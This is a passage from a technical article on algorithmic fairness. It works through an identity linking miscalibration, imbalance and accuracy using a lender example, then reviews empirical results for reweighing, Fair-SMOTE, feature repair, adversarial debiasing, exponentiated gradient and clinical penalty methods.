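Substituting the second equation into the first, and using the fact that Cov(Y, G) equals Cov(Y, E[G | Y]), leaves:

miscalibration + imbalance = Cov(Y − E[Z | Y], E[G | Y])

Both quantities on the right depend only on Y, which has two values, so their covariance is Var(Y) multiplied by how much each one changes when Y goes from 0 to 1. The second changes by the difference in group prevalence, P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0). The first changes by 1 − Var(Z)/Var(Y), because that ratio is the difference between the average scores of positives and negatives when a score is globally calibrated. Multiplying by Var(Y) gives Var(Y) − Var(Z), which is the score's mean squared error. The result is:

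miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. If both kinds of unfairness are zero at every score and outcome, the budget must be zero, so either the score is perfect or the base rates are equal. This is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The equation also implies that an intervention that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only shift the budget between miscalibration and imbalance. An intervention that makes a globally calibrated score less accurate therefore increases the total.

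A yes-or-no classifier fits the same framework if every selected person receives the classifier's overall precision as a score and every rejected person its overall false omission rate. Such a score is globally calibrated by construction. The identity becomes:

a₁ × precision gap + a₀ × false omission gap + (precision − false omission rate) × (b₁ × TPR gap + b₀ × FPR gap) = budget

The weights a₁ and a₀ apply to selected and rejected people, and b₁ and b₀ apply to people with positive and negative outcomes. The third term uses the precision and false omission rate for both groups combined.

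### The lender's budget

Among the lender's applicants, 700 would repay and 1,300 would default. Group A has 500 of each, so it makes up 71.4% of those who would repay and 38.5% of those who would default, a difference of 0.330. The lender's decisions do not change this difference. The mean squared error is initially 0.144, so the budget is 0.144 × 0.330, or 0.0476.

The precision gap shows how each part of the budget is calculated. The lender approves 35% of all applicants, and 5/7 of those approved are from group A and 2/7 from group B. The weight is 0.35 × 5/7 × 2/7, or 0.071, and multiplying it by the 20-point precision gap gives 0.0143. The table shows the other parts, with small discrepancies from rounding. "Better model" is the model that narrowed all six gaps.

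| | Start | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision gap | 0.0143 | 0.0293 | 0.0525 | 0.0067 |
| False omission gap | 0.0154 | 0.0203 | 0.0225 | 0.0095 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0297 | 0.0496 | 0.0750 | 0.0162 |
| TPR gap | 0.0086 | 0 | −0.0051 | 0.0029 |
| FPR gap | 0.0093 | 0 | −0.0138 | 0.0062 |
| Imbalance | 0.0179 | 0 | −0.0190 | 0.0091 |
| Budget | 0.0476 | 0.0496 | 0.0560 | 0.0253 |

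Equalized odds eliminates imbalance, so miscalibration must make up the entire budget and rises by 0.0199. Of that increase, 0.0179 replaces the imbalance the lender removed, and the remaining 0.0020 comes from less accurate decisions. This explains why the gaps in precision and false omission rates widened when the lender closed the gaps in error rates.

Under demographic parity, imbalance is negative because the TPR and FPR gaps now favor group B. Miscalibration must therefore exceed the budget by the size of the imbalance, which brings it to 0.0750. The budget is only 18% larger than at the start because the two parts partly cancel. Their absolute values add up to 0.0940, almost twice the original total.

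Gaps can also cancel within imbalance. With the lender's weights, a TPR gap of about 21.5 points in group A's favor would offset an FPR gap of 10 points in group B's favor, so imbalance would be zero even though the groups were treated unequally among both kinds of borrower. The budget is therefore the minimum total of the weighted gaps' absolute sizes, and the actual total can be much higher. Where gaps have opposite signs, an intervention may be able to shrink them together without improving accuracy. At the start, group A had the higher rate in all four of the lender's gaps, so none offset another and their weighted total was already the minimum for that level of accuracy.

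The better model lowers that minimum by almost half. Accuracy here means the mean squared error of the classifier's derived score, which Elzayn and Goldin note can diverge from the usual percentage of correct decisions. The identity also leaves out the gaps in selection rates and overall error rates, so the budget does not limit them directly. Equalized odds narrowed both gaps for the lender even though the budget rose.

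### Checking the identity on COMPAS

The identity is exact for a whole population and a perfectly calibrated score, but real samples are finite and calibration is approximate. To test how well it holds in practice, Elzayn and Goldin trained logistic regression, decision tree, random forest and gradient boosting models on COMPAS. They started with one feature and added more until they had used every feature except race. They then recalibrated each model's scores and estimated miscalibration by sorting the scores into 20 bins of equal size.

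For all four kinds of model, miscalibration plus imbalance closely matched the mean squared error multiplied by the difference in group prevalence. As the models gained features and became more accurate, this total fell roughly steadily, but its composition changed and some components changed sign. Results were similar on Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. Because the identity is a mathematical fact, the experiment mainly confirms that recalibration and binning are accurate enough to make the identity useful on datasets of this size. In the same paper's comparison, fairness methods mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another.

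The budget also depends heavily on the population. Chouldechova's COMPAS sample had 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. At the reoffending rates she found, Black defendants made up about 66% of those who reoffended and 55% of those who did not. That difference is about 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the lender, so a model with the same mean squared error would have a budget about a third as large.

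Elzayn and Goldin state several limits. Global calibration often requires adjusting the scores after training, and it may fail in some subpopulations or when the population changes. The identity covers one protected attribute with two groups, and other fairness metrics may relate to accuracy differently. It assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so it cannot detect unfairness in the records. It describes which combinations of gaps are possible, but not which are preferable.

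### Outcomes with more than two values

The conflict between separation and sufficiency can disappear when the outcome is not a simple yes or no. Benger and Ligett construct an example in which each person flips a coin three times. The coin is fair in one group and lands heads a quarter of the time in the other. The outcome is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the prediction is the number of heads. The group affects how many heads are likely but not their order. Once the number is known, the sequence gives no further information about the group, so sufficiency holds. Separation also holds because the sequence determines the number. The outcomes still differ between groups, and the prediction is still imperfect because knowing that there was one head doesn't tell us which flip produced it.

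Elzayn and Goldin give a similar example for regression, where the outcome is a number. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's inputs show only whether a person is in the lower or upper half, so it predicts 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The groups' average outcomes differ, at 0.70 and 0.30, but people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome receive the same prediction.

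This is possible because the budget for numerical outcomes is the covariance between the group's share at each outcome level and the average prediction error at that level. In the example, the group's share is constant within each half, and the model's overpredictions and underpredictions in each half average to zero. The covariance is therefore zero even though the model makes errors. More accurate predictions can also increase the budget in such settings if they remove errors that had been canceling one another.

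Elzayn and Goldin identify two conditions that together make the conflict return. The group's share of people must change in only one direction as the outcome rises, and the average prediction must never change by more than the outcome does. When both conditions hold, a globally calibrated model can satisfy calibration within groups and balance at every outcome level only if it predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are unrelated. The example violates the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome passes 0.5.

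## Interventions on the training data

Pre-processing methods change the training data to have a chosen statistical property, without changing the learning algorithm. Fairness metrics describe a trained model's predictions for new people, and those predictions may not have that property. Majumder and colleagues used reweighing to eliminate the gap in base rates between groups in the training data of three datasets. The resulting models still selected the groups at different rates on COMPAS and the heart-disease data. On German Credit, the gap in selection rates disappeared, but the model approved 97.5% of applicants.

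### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders described reweighing alongside methods that relabel or resample records. It gives each training record a weight that depends on its group a and its outcome y:

weight = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually does. The table shows the weights for the lender whose groups have base rates of 50% and 20%.

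| Group and outcome | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 500 | 17.5% | 25% | 0.70 | 350 |
| A, would default | 500 | 32.5% | 25% | 1.30 | 650 |
| B, would repay | 200 | 17.5% | 10% | 1.75 | 350 |
| B, would default | 800 | 32.5% | 40% | 0.81 | 650 |

The weighted base rate is 35% in both groups, so group membership alone does not predict repayment. But the weights do not change the features. If people in group A have higher incomes and income predicts repayment, a model trained on the weighted data can still approve a larger share of group A than of group B.

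A model that selects both groups at equal rates on the weighted data will usually select them at unequal rates in use, because real applicants have no weights. Suppose the trained model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. On the weighted data it selects 41% of each group, but among the lender's actual applicants it selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B. The TPR and FPR stay the same without the weights, because all records with the same group and outcome have the same weight. Reweighing can therefore do more for equalized odds than for demographic parity, although it doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

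In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with accurate outcome labels and found that reweighing logistic regression models shrank the gap in miss rates much more than the selection gap. They repeated each simulation 3,000 times with 10,000 people, and between 7% and 13.5% of each group had the positive outcome. When group A had the higher base rate, the selection gap fell from 4.1 points to 2.1 and the gap in miss rates from 10.3 to 2.1. When group A had the lower base rate, the selection gap fell from 3.8 points to 1.7 and the gap in miss rates from 15.8 to 2.6.

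They also explain how the weights act on a logistic regression that uses group membership as a feature. The log-odds of a probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)). With enough data and a correctly specified model, reweighing shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount:

shift = log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate

For the lender, the shift is −0.62 in group A and +0.77 in group B. At the usual cutoff of 50%, this has the same effect as keeping the original model and approving people in group A whose chance of repaying is at least 65% and people in group B whose chance is at least 32%. Reweighing therefore works like setting a different threshold for each group, although nobody chose these thresholds explicitly.

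This also explains why the selection gap only halved. In the simulations, otherwise identical people from the two groups differed by 0.7 in log-odds. The base rates of 13.5% and 10% differ by 0.34 in log-odds, so the weights removed about half of the 0.7 difference.

Part of the improvement came from worse predictions for the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in the miss-rate gap. The outcome also depended on the learning algorithm. With a decision tree, the gap in this setting was only 0.3 points before reweighing and 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterward.

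### Reweighing measured on 26 metrics

Majumder and colleagues trained logistic regression models on seven datasets, with 25 runs on each, and calculated 26 metrics from their predictions. They compared an ordinary model with reweighing and with a meta-classifier, an in-processing method that takes a fairness metric as an input. The table gives the median gaps on COMPAS. Each gap is the disadvantaged group's rate minus the other group's, in percentage points. The positive class is "did not reoffend."

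| Gap | Ordinary model | Reweighing | Meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −26.4 | −4.9 | −20.5 |
| True positive rate | −27.3 | −0.4 | −21.2 |
| False positive rate | −18.6 | −1.4 | −17.0 |
| Error rate | −3.3 | −1.6 | −4.2 |
| False discovery rate | +4.0 | +13.8 | +3.7 |
| False omission rate | −6.7 | −11.3 | −6.1 |

Reweighing widened the gaps in false discovery and false omission rates, in the directions that equalized odds implies when base rates differ. The meta-classifier barely changed these gaps, but it also removed less than a quarter of the gaps in selection rate and true positive rate.

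The paper also counts how many of the 26 metrics moved toward their ideal values on each dataset, but its text and table caption contradict each other about which column shows the improvements. The COMPAS medians support the caption, though they don't match it exactly. After reweighing, 21 of the 26 medians were closer to their ideal values, whereas 15 metrics improved if the caption is right and 7 if the text is right.

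| Dataset | Reweighing: improved | Reweighing: worsened | Meta-classifier: improved | Meta-classifier: worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| COMPAS | 15 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Heart disease | 17 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| German Credit | 19 | 6 | 19 | 7 |
| Bank Marketing | 16 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| Titanic survival | 11 | 15 | 17 | 9 |
| Student grades | 15 | 7 | 12 | 10 |

Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by 106 to 59 for reweighing and by 107 to 61 for the meta-classifier. These totals overstate how broad the improvement was, because many of the metrics overlap. Some are complements, such as the gaps in true positive rate and miss rate, and several rates appear both as a difference and as a ratio. On COMPAS, five medians moved away from their ideal values after reweighing. Four were the differences and ratios for the false discovery and false omission rates. The fifth was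 the overall selection rate, which does not compare groups.

The pattern was different on the heart-disease data, where reweighing reduced the median false discovery gap from 9.1 points to 0.9. The median TPR gap went from 10.6 points in one group's favor to 13.0 in the other's, and the median false omission gap grew from 14.0 points to 21.1. These figures are imprecise because the dataset has only 297 patients. After reweighing, the TPR gap had an interquartile range of 23 points across runs.

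### Rebalancing with synthetic examples

Fair-SMOTE adds artificial records to the training data, each resembling existing ones, until every combination of group and outcome is equally common. The lender's most common combination is people in group B who would default, with 800 records. Fair-SMOTE would therefore add 300 records for people in group A who would repay, 300 for those in group A who would default, and 600 for those in group B who would repay. Both groups would then have a base rate of 50%.

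Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, worked out what equal base rates in the training data can achieve. When a logistic regression uses group membership as a feature, training makes the weighted prediction errors in each group add up to zero. Let c₁ be the average score of a group's positive cases and c₀ the average score of its negative cases. Then in each group:

weighted positives × (1 − c₁) = weighted negatives × c₀

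If c₁ and c₀ are the same in every group, the ratio of weighted positives to weighted negatives must be the same too. Equalized odds, measured here by average scores, therefore requires equal base rates in the training data, but equal base rates do not guarantee it. Reweighing and Fair-SMOTE both equalize the base rates.

Fair-SMOTE also makes the two outcomes equally common, which simplifies the equation to c₁ + c₀ = 1 in every group. The two signed gaps must then average to zero, but they can still be +10 and −10 points. This happens, for example, when the average scores are 0.8 and 0.2 in group A and 0.7 and 0.3 in group B.

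Equal average scores do not ensure equal decisions either. Yu and colleagues tested their own method, FairBalance, which achieves the same balance with weights instead of synthetic records. On the training set of credit-card default data, the average odds gap was zero in scores but 12 points in decisions made at a 50% cutoff. The TPR gap in those decisions was 17 points.

On new data, both methods narrowed the gaps in error rates on Adult and COMPAS. The table shows medians over 30 random splits. The TPR gap is the largest difference in true positive rate between any two of the four groups defined by sex and race.

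| Method | Adult: TPR gap | Adult: accuracy | COMPAS: TPR gap | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 points | 85% | 23 points | 67% |
| Reweighing | 17 points | 84% | 11 points | 67% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 7 points | 81% | 8 points | 65% |
| FairBalance | 8 points | 81% | 7 points | 66% |

Accuracy falls more on Adult, where only 24% of people have the high-income label, well below the training base rate of 50%. Yu and colleagues did not measure gaps in precision or false omission rates, the two gaps that reweighing widened on COMPAS.

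### The disparate impact remover

The disparate impact remover edits the existing features so that they no longer reveal group membership, whereas changing weights or adding records leaves those features unchanged. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, designed it around the 80% rule, a US guideline that the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's.

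They show that any classifier that breaks the rule reveals information about group membership. Suppose a lender approves 25% of group A and just under 20% of group B. Someone who guesses that approved applicants are from A and rejected ones are from B will misclassify 75% of group A and just under 20% of group B. The average error is just under 47.5%, slightly better than the 50% of blind guessing. So if the features carry no information about the group, no classifier that uses only those features can break the rule.

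The method repairs one numerical feature at a time:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group.
2. Find the value at that rank in every group.
3. Replace the person's value with the median of those values.

In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, and the repair gives both of them 625. The repair keeps the order of people within each group the same.

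After a full repair, each feature has the same distribution in both groups, but combinations of features may not. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has high savings, but these are the same people in group A, while nobody in group B has both. A model that requires both would approve half of group A and none of group B. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) found that men's and women's selection rates still differed after repairing the features.

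The repair also removes differences that help predict the outcome. Feldman and colleagues measured the loss with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. A full repair lowered it from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on German Credit, which is no better than guessing. Partial repairs, which move each value only part of the way, preserve more accuracy, but a few of them reversed the selection gap.

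Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, found that the ratio of the groups' base rates on the Adult dataset was 0.36 both before and after applying the disparate impact remover, and concluded that the method has little effect. But that ratio depends only on the outcome labels, which the method never changes, so the comparison doesn't show how the method affects a trained model's predictions.

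### Learned fair representations

Editing each feature separately misses combinations of features, so another approach replaces the whole record. Learned fair representations describe each person by their relation to a set of prototypes, which are typical profiles learned from the data. The method tries to distribute both groups over the prototypes in the same proportions, while keeping as much other information as possible and reproducing the original classifications. If the proportions matched exactly, any model using only the prototypes would satisfy demographic parity. In practice, the method balances matching the proportions against the other two goals.

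This compromise can make the data useless. When Oldfield and colleagues applied the method to German Credit, it labeled every applicant a good risk, which made the groups equal but left a model nothing to learn. On COMPAS, the share of positive labels fell from 53% to 3%. The difference between the groups' base rates shrank from 13.5 points to 0.8, but their ratio stayed at 0.79 because both rates fell by about the same proportion.

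### Removing group information from medical images

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of removing group information from a representation, the features a model computes from its raw input. Such a representation can be learned in a separate step before training or during training itself.

Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group. Predictions computed from it then do too, which guarantees demographic parity (independence). Class-conditional invariance requires the same distribution across groups only among people with the same outcome, so it guarantees equalized odds (separation). Exact invariance of either kind is therefore subject to the conflicts between independence, separation and sufficiency.

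Parikh and colleagues tested both on chest X-rays, predicting edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in women and men. They removed half of the women's positive cases to widen the difference in base rates. The second column of the table shows how well a separate model could recover a patient's sex from the representation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration gap is the difference between women and men in how far the average predicted risk was from the actual rate. All gaps are in percentage points.

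| Task and model | Sex recoverable | Selection gap | Equalized-odds gap | Precision gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, ordinary | 0.98 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.62 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| Cardiomegaly, ordinary | 0.98 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Cardiomegaly, marginal | 0.64 | 1 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| Cardiomegaly, class-conditional | 0.62 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 5 |

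Both approaches improved their own target metric and the other's. Marginal removal roughly halved the equalized-odds gap, and class-conditional removal cut the selection gap by about two-thirds. Precision and calibration became less equal in all four cases. The models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about as well as before.

Only the paper's experiments on tabular data support its claim that marginal removal harms equalized odds. In those experiments, the equalized-odds gap widened on four of five datasets, including from 28 points to 40 on Adult and from 5 to 31 on Dutch census data, where the groups' base rates were 20% and 62%. On the fifth, COMPAS, it narrowed from 15 points to 11.

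The X-ray results may differ because the ordinary models encoded far more about sex than the diagnoses required. Sex could be recovered almost perfectly from them, even among patients with the same diagnosis, and the intervention did not remove all of this information. Parikh and colleagues suggest that incomplete removal also explains earlier reports of benefits from this kind of method.

The evidence for class-conditional removal on tabular data is less certain. The paper's main results show the equalized-odds gap on Adult falling from 28 points to 8, but its table of individual runs lists gaps of 41 to 48 points.

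A change in base rates after training breaks marginal invariance but not class-conditional invariance, because it alters the mix of positive and negative cases in each group without changing how either kind of case is represented. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and evaluated them on populations with increasingly unequal ones. Under marginal removal, the selection gap grew from 2 points to 19. Under class-conditional removal, the equalized-odds gap fell from 5 points to 3, while the selection gap grew from 1 point to 32.

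## Interventions during training

In-processing methods add a fairness term to the objective that training minimizes. They act on the predictions instead of the data, so they can target a chosen metric more directly. But the objective usually contains only one fairness metric, so training can make the others better or worse, depending on which changes most easily improve the targeted one.

### Penalties on the loss

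The simplest approach adds a penalty to the loss, the measure of prediction error that training normally minimizes:

objective = prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty

The developer chooses λ, and a larger value puts more weight on fairness. The penalty determines which metric is targeted. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) used a penalty that squares the difference between each group's average score and the overall average. Comparing these averages among all patients targets demographic parity, comparing them only among patients with a positive outcome targets equal opportunity, and comparing them separately within each outcome targets equalized odds.

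None of these penalties contains a term for precision or calibration. Minimizing the prediction loss encourages calibration, because the loss is lowest when scores match the actual outcome rates, but the penalty can move scores away from those rates. In the lender example, where the base rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B, scores that are calibrated within groups have those same averages. A demographic parity penalty on the averages reaches zero only when they are equal. If both become 35%, the scores understate repayment by an average of 15 points in group A and overstate it by 15 in group B. With any other common average, the two errors still add up to at least 30 points.

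The prejudice remover, which Kamishima and colleagues developed for logistic regression, penalizes the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute. This quantity is the departure from independence in Benger and Ligett's equation, so the equation limits how the other two departures can change. At the start, the lender's predictions departed from independence by 0.073 bits and from separation and sufficiency by 0.019 bits each. If a penalty removes all 0.073 bits, the departure from sufficiency must grow by 0.073 bits more than the departure from separation does. Separation can improve by at most 0.019 bits, so sufficiency must worsen by at least 0.054 bits.

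### Adversaries that predict the protected attribute

Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed penalty with a second model. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor to estimate the outcome and an adversary to predict a person's group from the predictor's output. Each update to the predictor combines a change that reduces its own prediction loss with one that increases the adversary's loss. The method removes any part of the first change that would help the adversary.

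The adversary's inputs determine which fairness metric the training targets. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the predictor can defeat it only by making predictions independent of group, which is demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, the target becomes equalized odds, because the outcome already contains some information about group. For example, 71% of the lender's applicants who would repay are from group A. An adversary given the outcome already has this information, so the predictor is penalized only when its predictions reveal more about group. Training the adversary only on people with positive outcomes targets equal opportunity.

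In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary logistic regression gave a useful feature and the protected attribute weights of about 0.7 each. Training with an adversary for demographic parity changed the weights to about 0.6 and −0.6. The useful feature was correlated with group membership, and the negative weight canceled that correlation.

They then targeted equalized odds on the Adult dataset, using logistic regression to predict high income. The table shows the gaps between men and women on the test data, calculated from the published confusion matrices.

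| Gap (men minus women, in points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (targeted) | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| False positive rate (targeted) | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Selection rate | 17.2 | 10.0 |
| Error rate | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Precision | 1.7 | 26.4 |
| False omission rate | 9.4 | 11.2 |

Both targeted gaps almost disappeared, and the gaps in selection and error rates narrowed. But precision, which had been nearly equal, became very unequal. Precision for women fell from 73% to 51%, because the number of women wrongly predicted to have a high income rose from 120 to 313, while the number correctly predicted rose only from 325 to 327.

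The gap in true positive rates narrowed because men's rate fell from 63% to 57%, while women's stayed at 55%. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, so a report of accuracy and equalized odds would not have shown most of these changes. The comparison uses one training run with the adversary and one without, but the change in women's precision is far too large to be sampling error.

Early attempts to achieve equalized odds through adversarial training often produced models that were closer to demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the adversary more weight as training went on.

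### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, treat fairness as a constraint. The developer states how large a gap is acceptable, and the method looks for the most accurate classifier within that limit. It combines the two requirements in a Lagrangian, a formula that adds a price for each broken constraint:

error rate + sum of [multiplier × (violation − allowed violation)]

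The violation is a group's difference from the overall rate, such as its selection rate minus everyone's. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, describe the search as a game between a learner, which chooses classifiers, and an auditor, which sets the multipliers. The best-known version, exponentiated gradient, works as follows:

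1. Set a multiplier for each constraint, with a cap on their total.
2. Convert the multipliers into a cost for approving or rejecting each person in the training data.
3. Train a classifier to minimize the total cost, using any algorithm that accepts such costs.
4. Measure the violations and raise the multipliers on the constraints that the classifiers break.
5. Repeat until neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.

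The result is a collection of classifiers, one of which is drawn at random for each prediction.

For demographic parity, the penalty for approving an applicant depends on their group. Suppose a mistake has a penalty of 1, and the lender's multipliers add 0.3 to the penalty for approving anyone in group A and subtract 0.3 in group B. Approving someone in group A whose chance of repaying is q then has an expected penalty of (1 − q) + 0.3, and rejecting them has an expected penalty of q. Approval has the lower expected penalty when q is above 65% in group A and above 35% in group B. If the classifier can use group membership, the penalties therefore act like a separate threshold for each group.

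For equalized odds, the adjustment also depends on the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues note that the weights used in reweighing are one possible setting of these costs, even though reweighing was designed for demographic parity. The lender's figures confirm it:

| Group and outcome | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 |
| A, would default | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
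| B, would repay | −0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| B, would default | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The differences equal the lender's reweighing weights. Reweighing sets these weights once, from the base rates, whereas exponentiated gradient keeps adjusting them until the measured fairness violation is small enough.

The guarantee covers only the chosen metric. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that, in a related version, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the allowed violation. If each group may differ from the overall selection rate by up to 5 percentage points, two groups may differ from each other by up to 10. Sampling error adds to this gap on new data, especially in small groups.

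The method cannot target precision or calibration, which equalized odds tends to worsen when base rates differ. Each constraint must compare rates within sets of people that are fixed before training, such as everyone in group B or everyone in group B who would repay. Precision is a rate among the people the classifier selects, and that set changes with the classifier.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, law school and Dutch census data. It removed much of the targeted disparity, usually with little loss of accuracy, but they plotted only classification error and the targeted violation. This practice continues in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), which compares methods on accuracy and the demographic parity gap. Such experiments can show that a method reduces the targeted disparity efficiently, but they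 provide no evidence about its effect on other fairness metrics.

### Trading imbalance for miscalibration

Elzayn and Goldin directly measured the trade-off between miscalibration (unequal outcomes at the same score) and imbalance (unequal scores for the same outcome), the two quantities in their accounting identity. They tested race in COMPAS, sex in Adult, and age in German Credit and Bank Marketing, using models that did not include the protected attribute as a feature.

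One study ran exponentiated gradient with five targets: demographic parity, equalized odds, true positive rates, false positive rates and error rates. It compared these runs with reweighing and three post-processing methods from AIF360. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the total unfairness budget.

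The identity already requires the exchange when accuracy does not improve, so the new finding is the loss of accuracy.

The Adult results of Zhang and colleagues give an idea of the sizes involved. Applying the classifier version of the identity to their confusion matrices produces these figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.0182 | 0.0292 |
| Imbalance | 0.0093 | 0.0008 |
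| Total budget | 0.0275 | 0.0300 |

The adversary removed over 90% of the imbalance. Miscalibration rose by more than imbalance fell, and the total grew by 9%.

Elzayn and Goldin also trained logistic regression models with a penalty on imbalance, whose strength a developer can adjust. On these data, strengthening the penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration. The total of the two rose because the models became less accurate.

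In a second version, they penalized imbalance only among people with positive outcomes, which corresponds to equal opportunity. On some datasets, imbalance among people with negative outcomes also improved, but on COMPAS, imbalance among people who did not reoffend changed so much that its sign reversed. The published formula may contribute to this reversal because it penalizes the signed imbalance rather than its absolute size. Taken literally, it keeps rewarding movement in the same direction after the imbalance reaches zero.

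### Clinical risk models

Pfohl and colleagues ran a much larger test of penalties, using hospital and insurance records. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days.

| Database | Patients or admissions | Outcomes | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | 3 | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
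| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | 2 | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 26,170 | 4 | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

This gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. For each one, the researchers tested six penalties at ten strengths (λ from 0.001 to 10). Each penalty targeted demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, and compared either the groups' average scores or their whole score distributions. The fairness metrics used whole distributions, so the results do not depend on a cutoff for "high risk."

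The penalties usually improved the metrics they targeted. But when the target was equal opportunity between the sexes in predicting readmission at Stanford, the strongest penalty increased the violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069. Each figure is the sum of the distances between each group's distribution of predicted risks and the overall distribution, so zero means that the distributions match.

Spillover between demographic parity and equal opportunity went both ways:

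| Prediction and attribute | Target | Untargeted metric |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, all three attributes (Stanford) | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity worsened |
| Readmission, age (Stanford) | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity improved |
| Death in hospital, race and ethnicity (Stanford) | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity moved with the target |
| Long stay or readmission, sex (Optum) | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity conflicted with the target |

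For readmission and age, the demographic parity violation fell from 0.041 to 0.0010, but the model also became much worse at ranking patients by risk in every age group. A model that gives everyone nearly the same risk satisfies both metrics, so an improvement in the untargeted metric may only mean that the predictions have lost information about patients' risk.

Calibration was good in most groups before the intervention. Penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds generally made each group's predicted risks less accurate as λ increased, while demographic parity penalties sometimes had little effect. All the penalties could also create differences in calibration between groups, but did not always do so. Large effects of this kind were concentrated in a few groups, so an average over groups could hide them.

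Pfohl and colleagues also measured ranking across groups, meaning how often a patient who has the outcome receives a higher risk score than a patient from another group who does not. This rate mostly fell as the penalties became stronger, whichever metric they targeted. In some cases the groups' rates converged, with at least one group's rising and others' falling.

Nearly all the equal opportunity and equalized odds penalties steadily worsened ranking within groups. Demographic parity penalties had less predictable effects and occasionally improved it. For example, one raised the AUROC for readmission among Black patients at Stanford from 0.66 to 0.69. The AUROC is the chance that a patient with the outcome receives a higher score than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

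In an interview for Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), Pfohl said satisfying one notion of fairness means failing another. The results of Pfohl's study are more mixed, since demographic parity and equal opportunity sometimes improved together. The evidence of harm is stronger for predictive performance than for any particular pair of fairness metrics. According to the paper, penalties may also exaggerate the trade-offs compared with methods that enforce fairness as a constraint.

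### Results that point the other way

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that exponentiated gradient mostly improved a fairness metric it did not target. The experiment simulated loan applications under 16 combinations of bias. With demographic parity as the constraint, the gap in selection rates fell close to zero in most cases. The untargeted gap, which the paper abbreviates as EOD, also shrank considerably. Both common meanings of EOD include the gap in true positive rates.

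Surprisingly, the demographic parity constraint reduced EOD more than the equalized odds constraint did. For models trained on the whole dataset at once, the equalized odds constraint mostly improved either metric only negligibly. For models that learned from a stream of applications, it improved both metrics substantially in 15 of the 16 cases, but demographic parity still ranked first in 15.

These results conflict with the cases in which Pfohl and colleagues found a trade-off between demographic parity and equal opportunity. The starting point may explain some of the difference. In the streaming models, both gaps were very large before the intervention and favored the same group, so the EOD could shrink a lot before it reversed. The results do not contradict Elzayn and Goldin, because the simulation's two fairness metrics fall under independence and separation, and neither measures whether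 an approval means the same thing in both groups.

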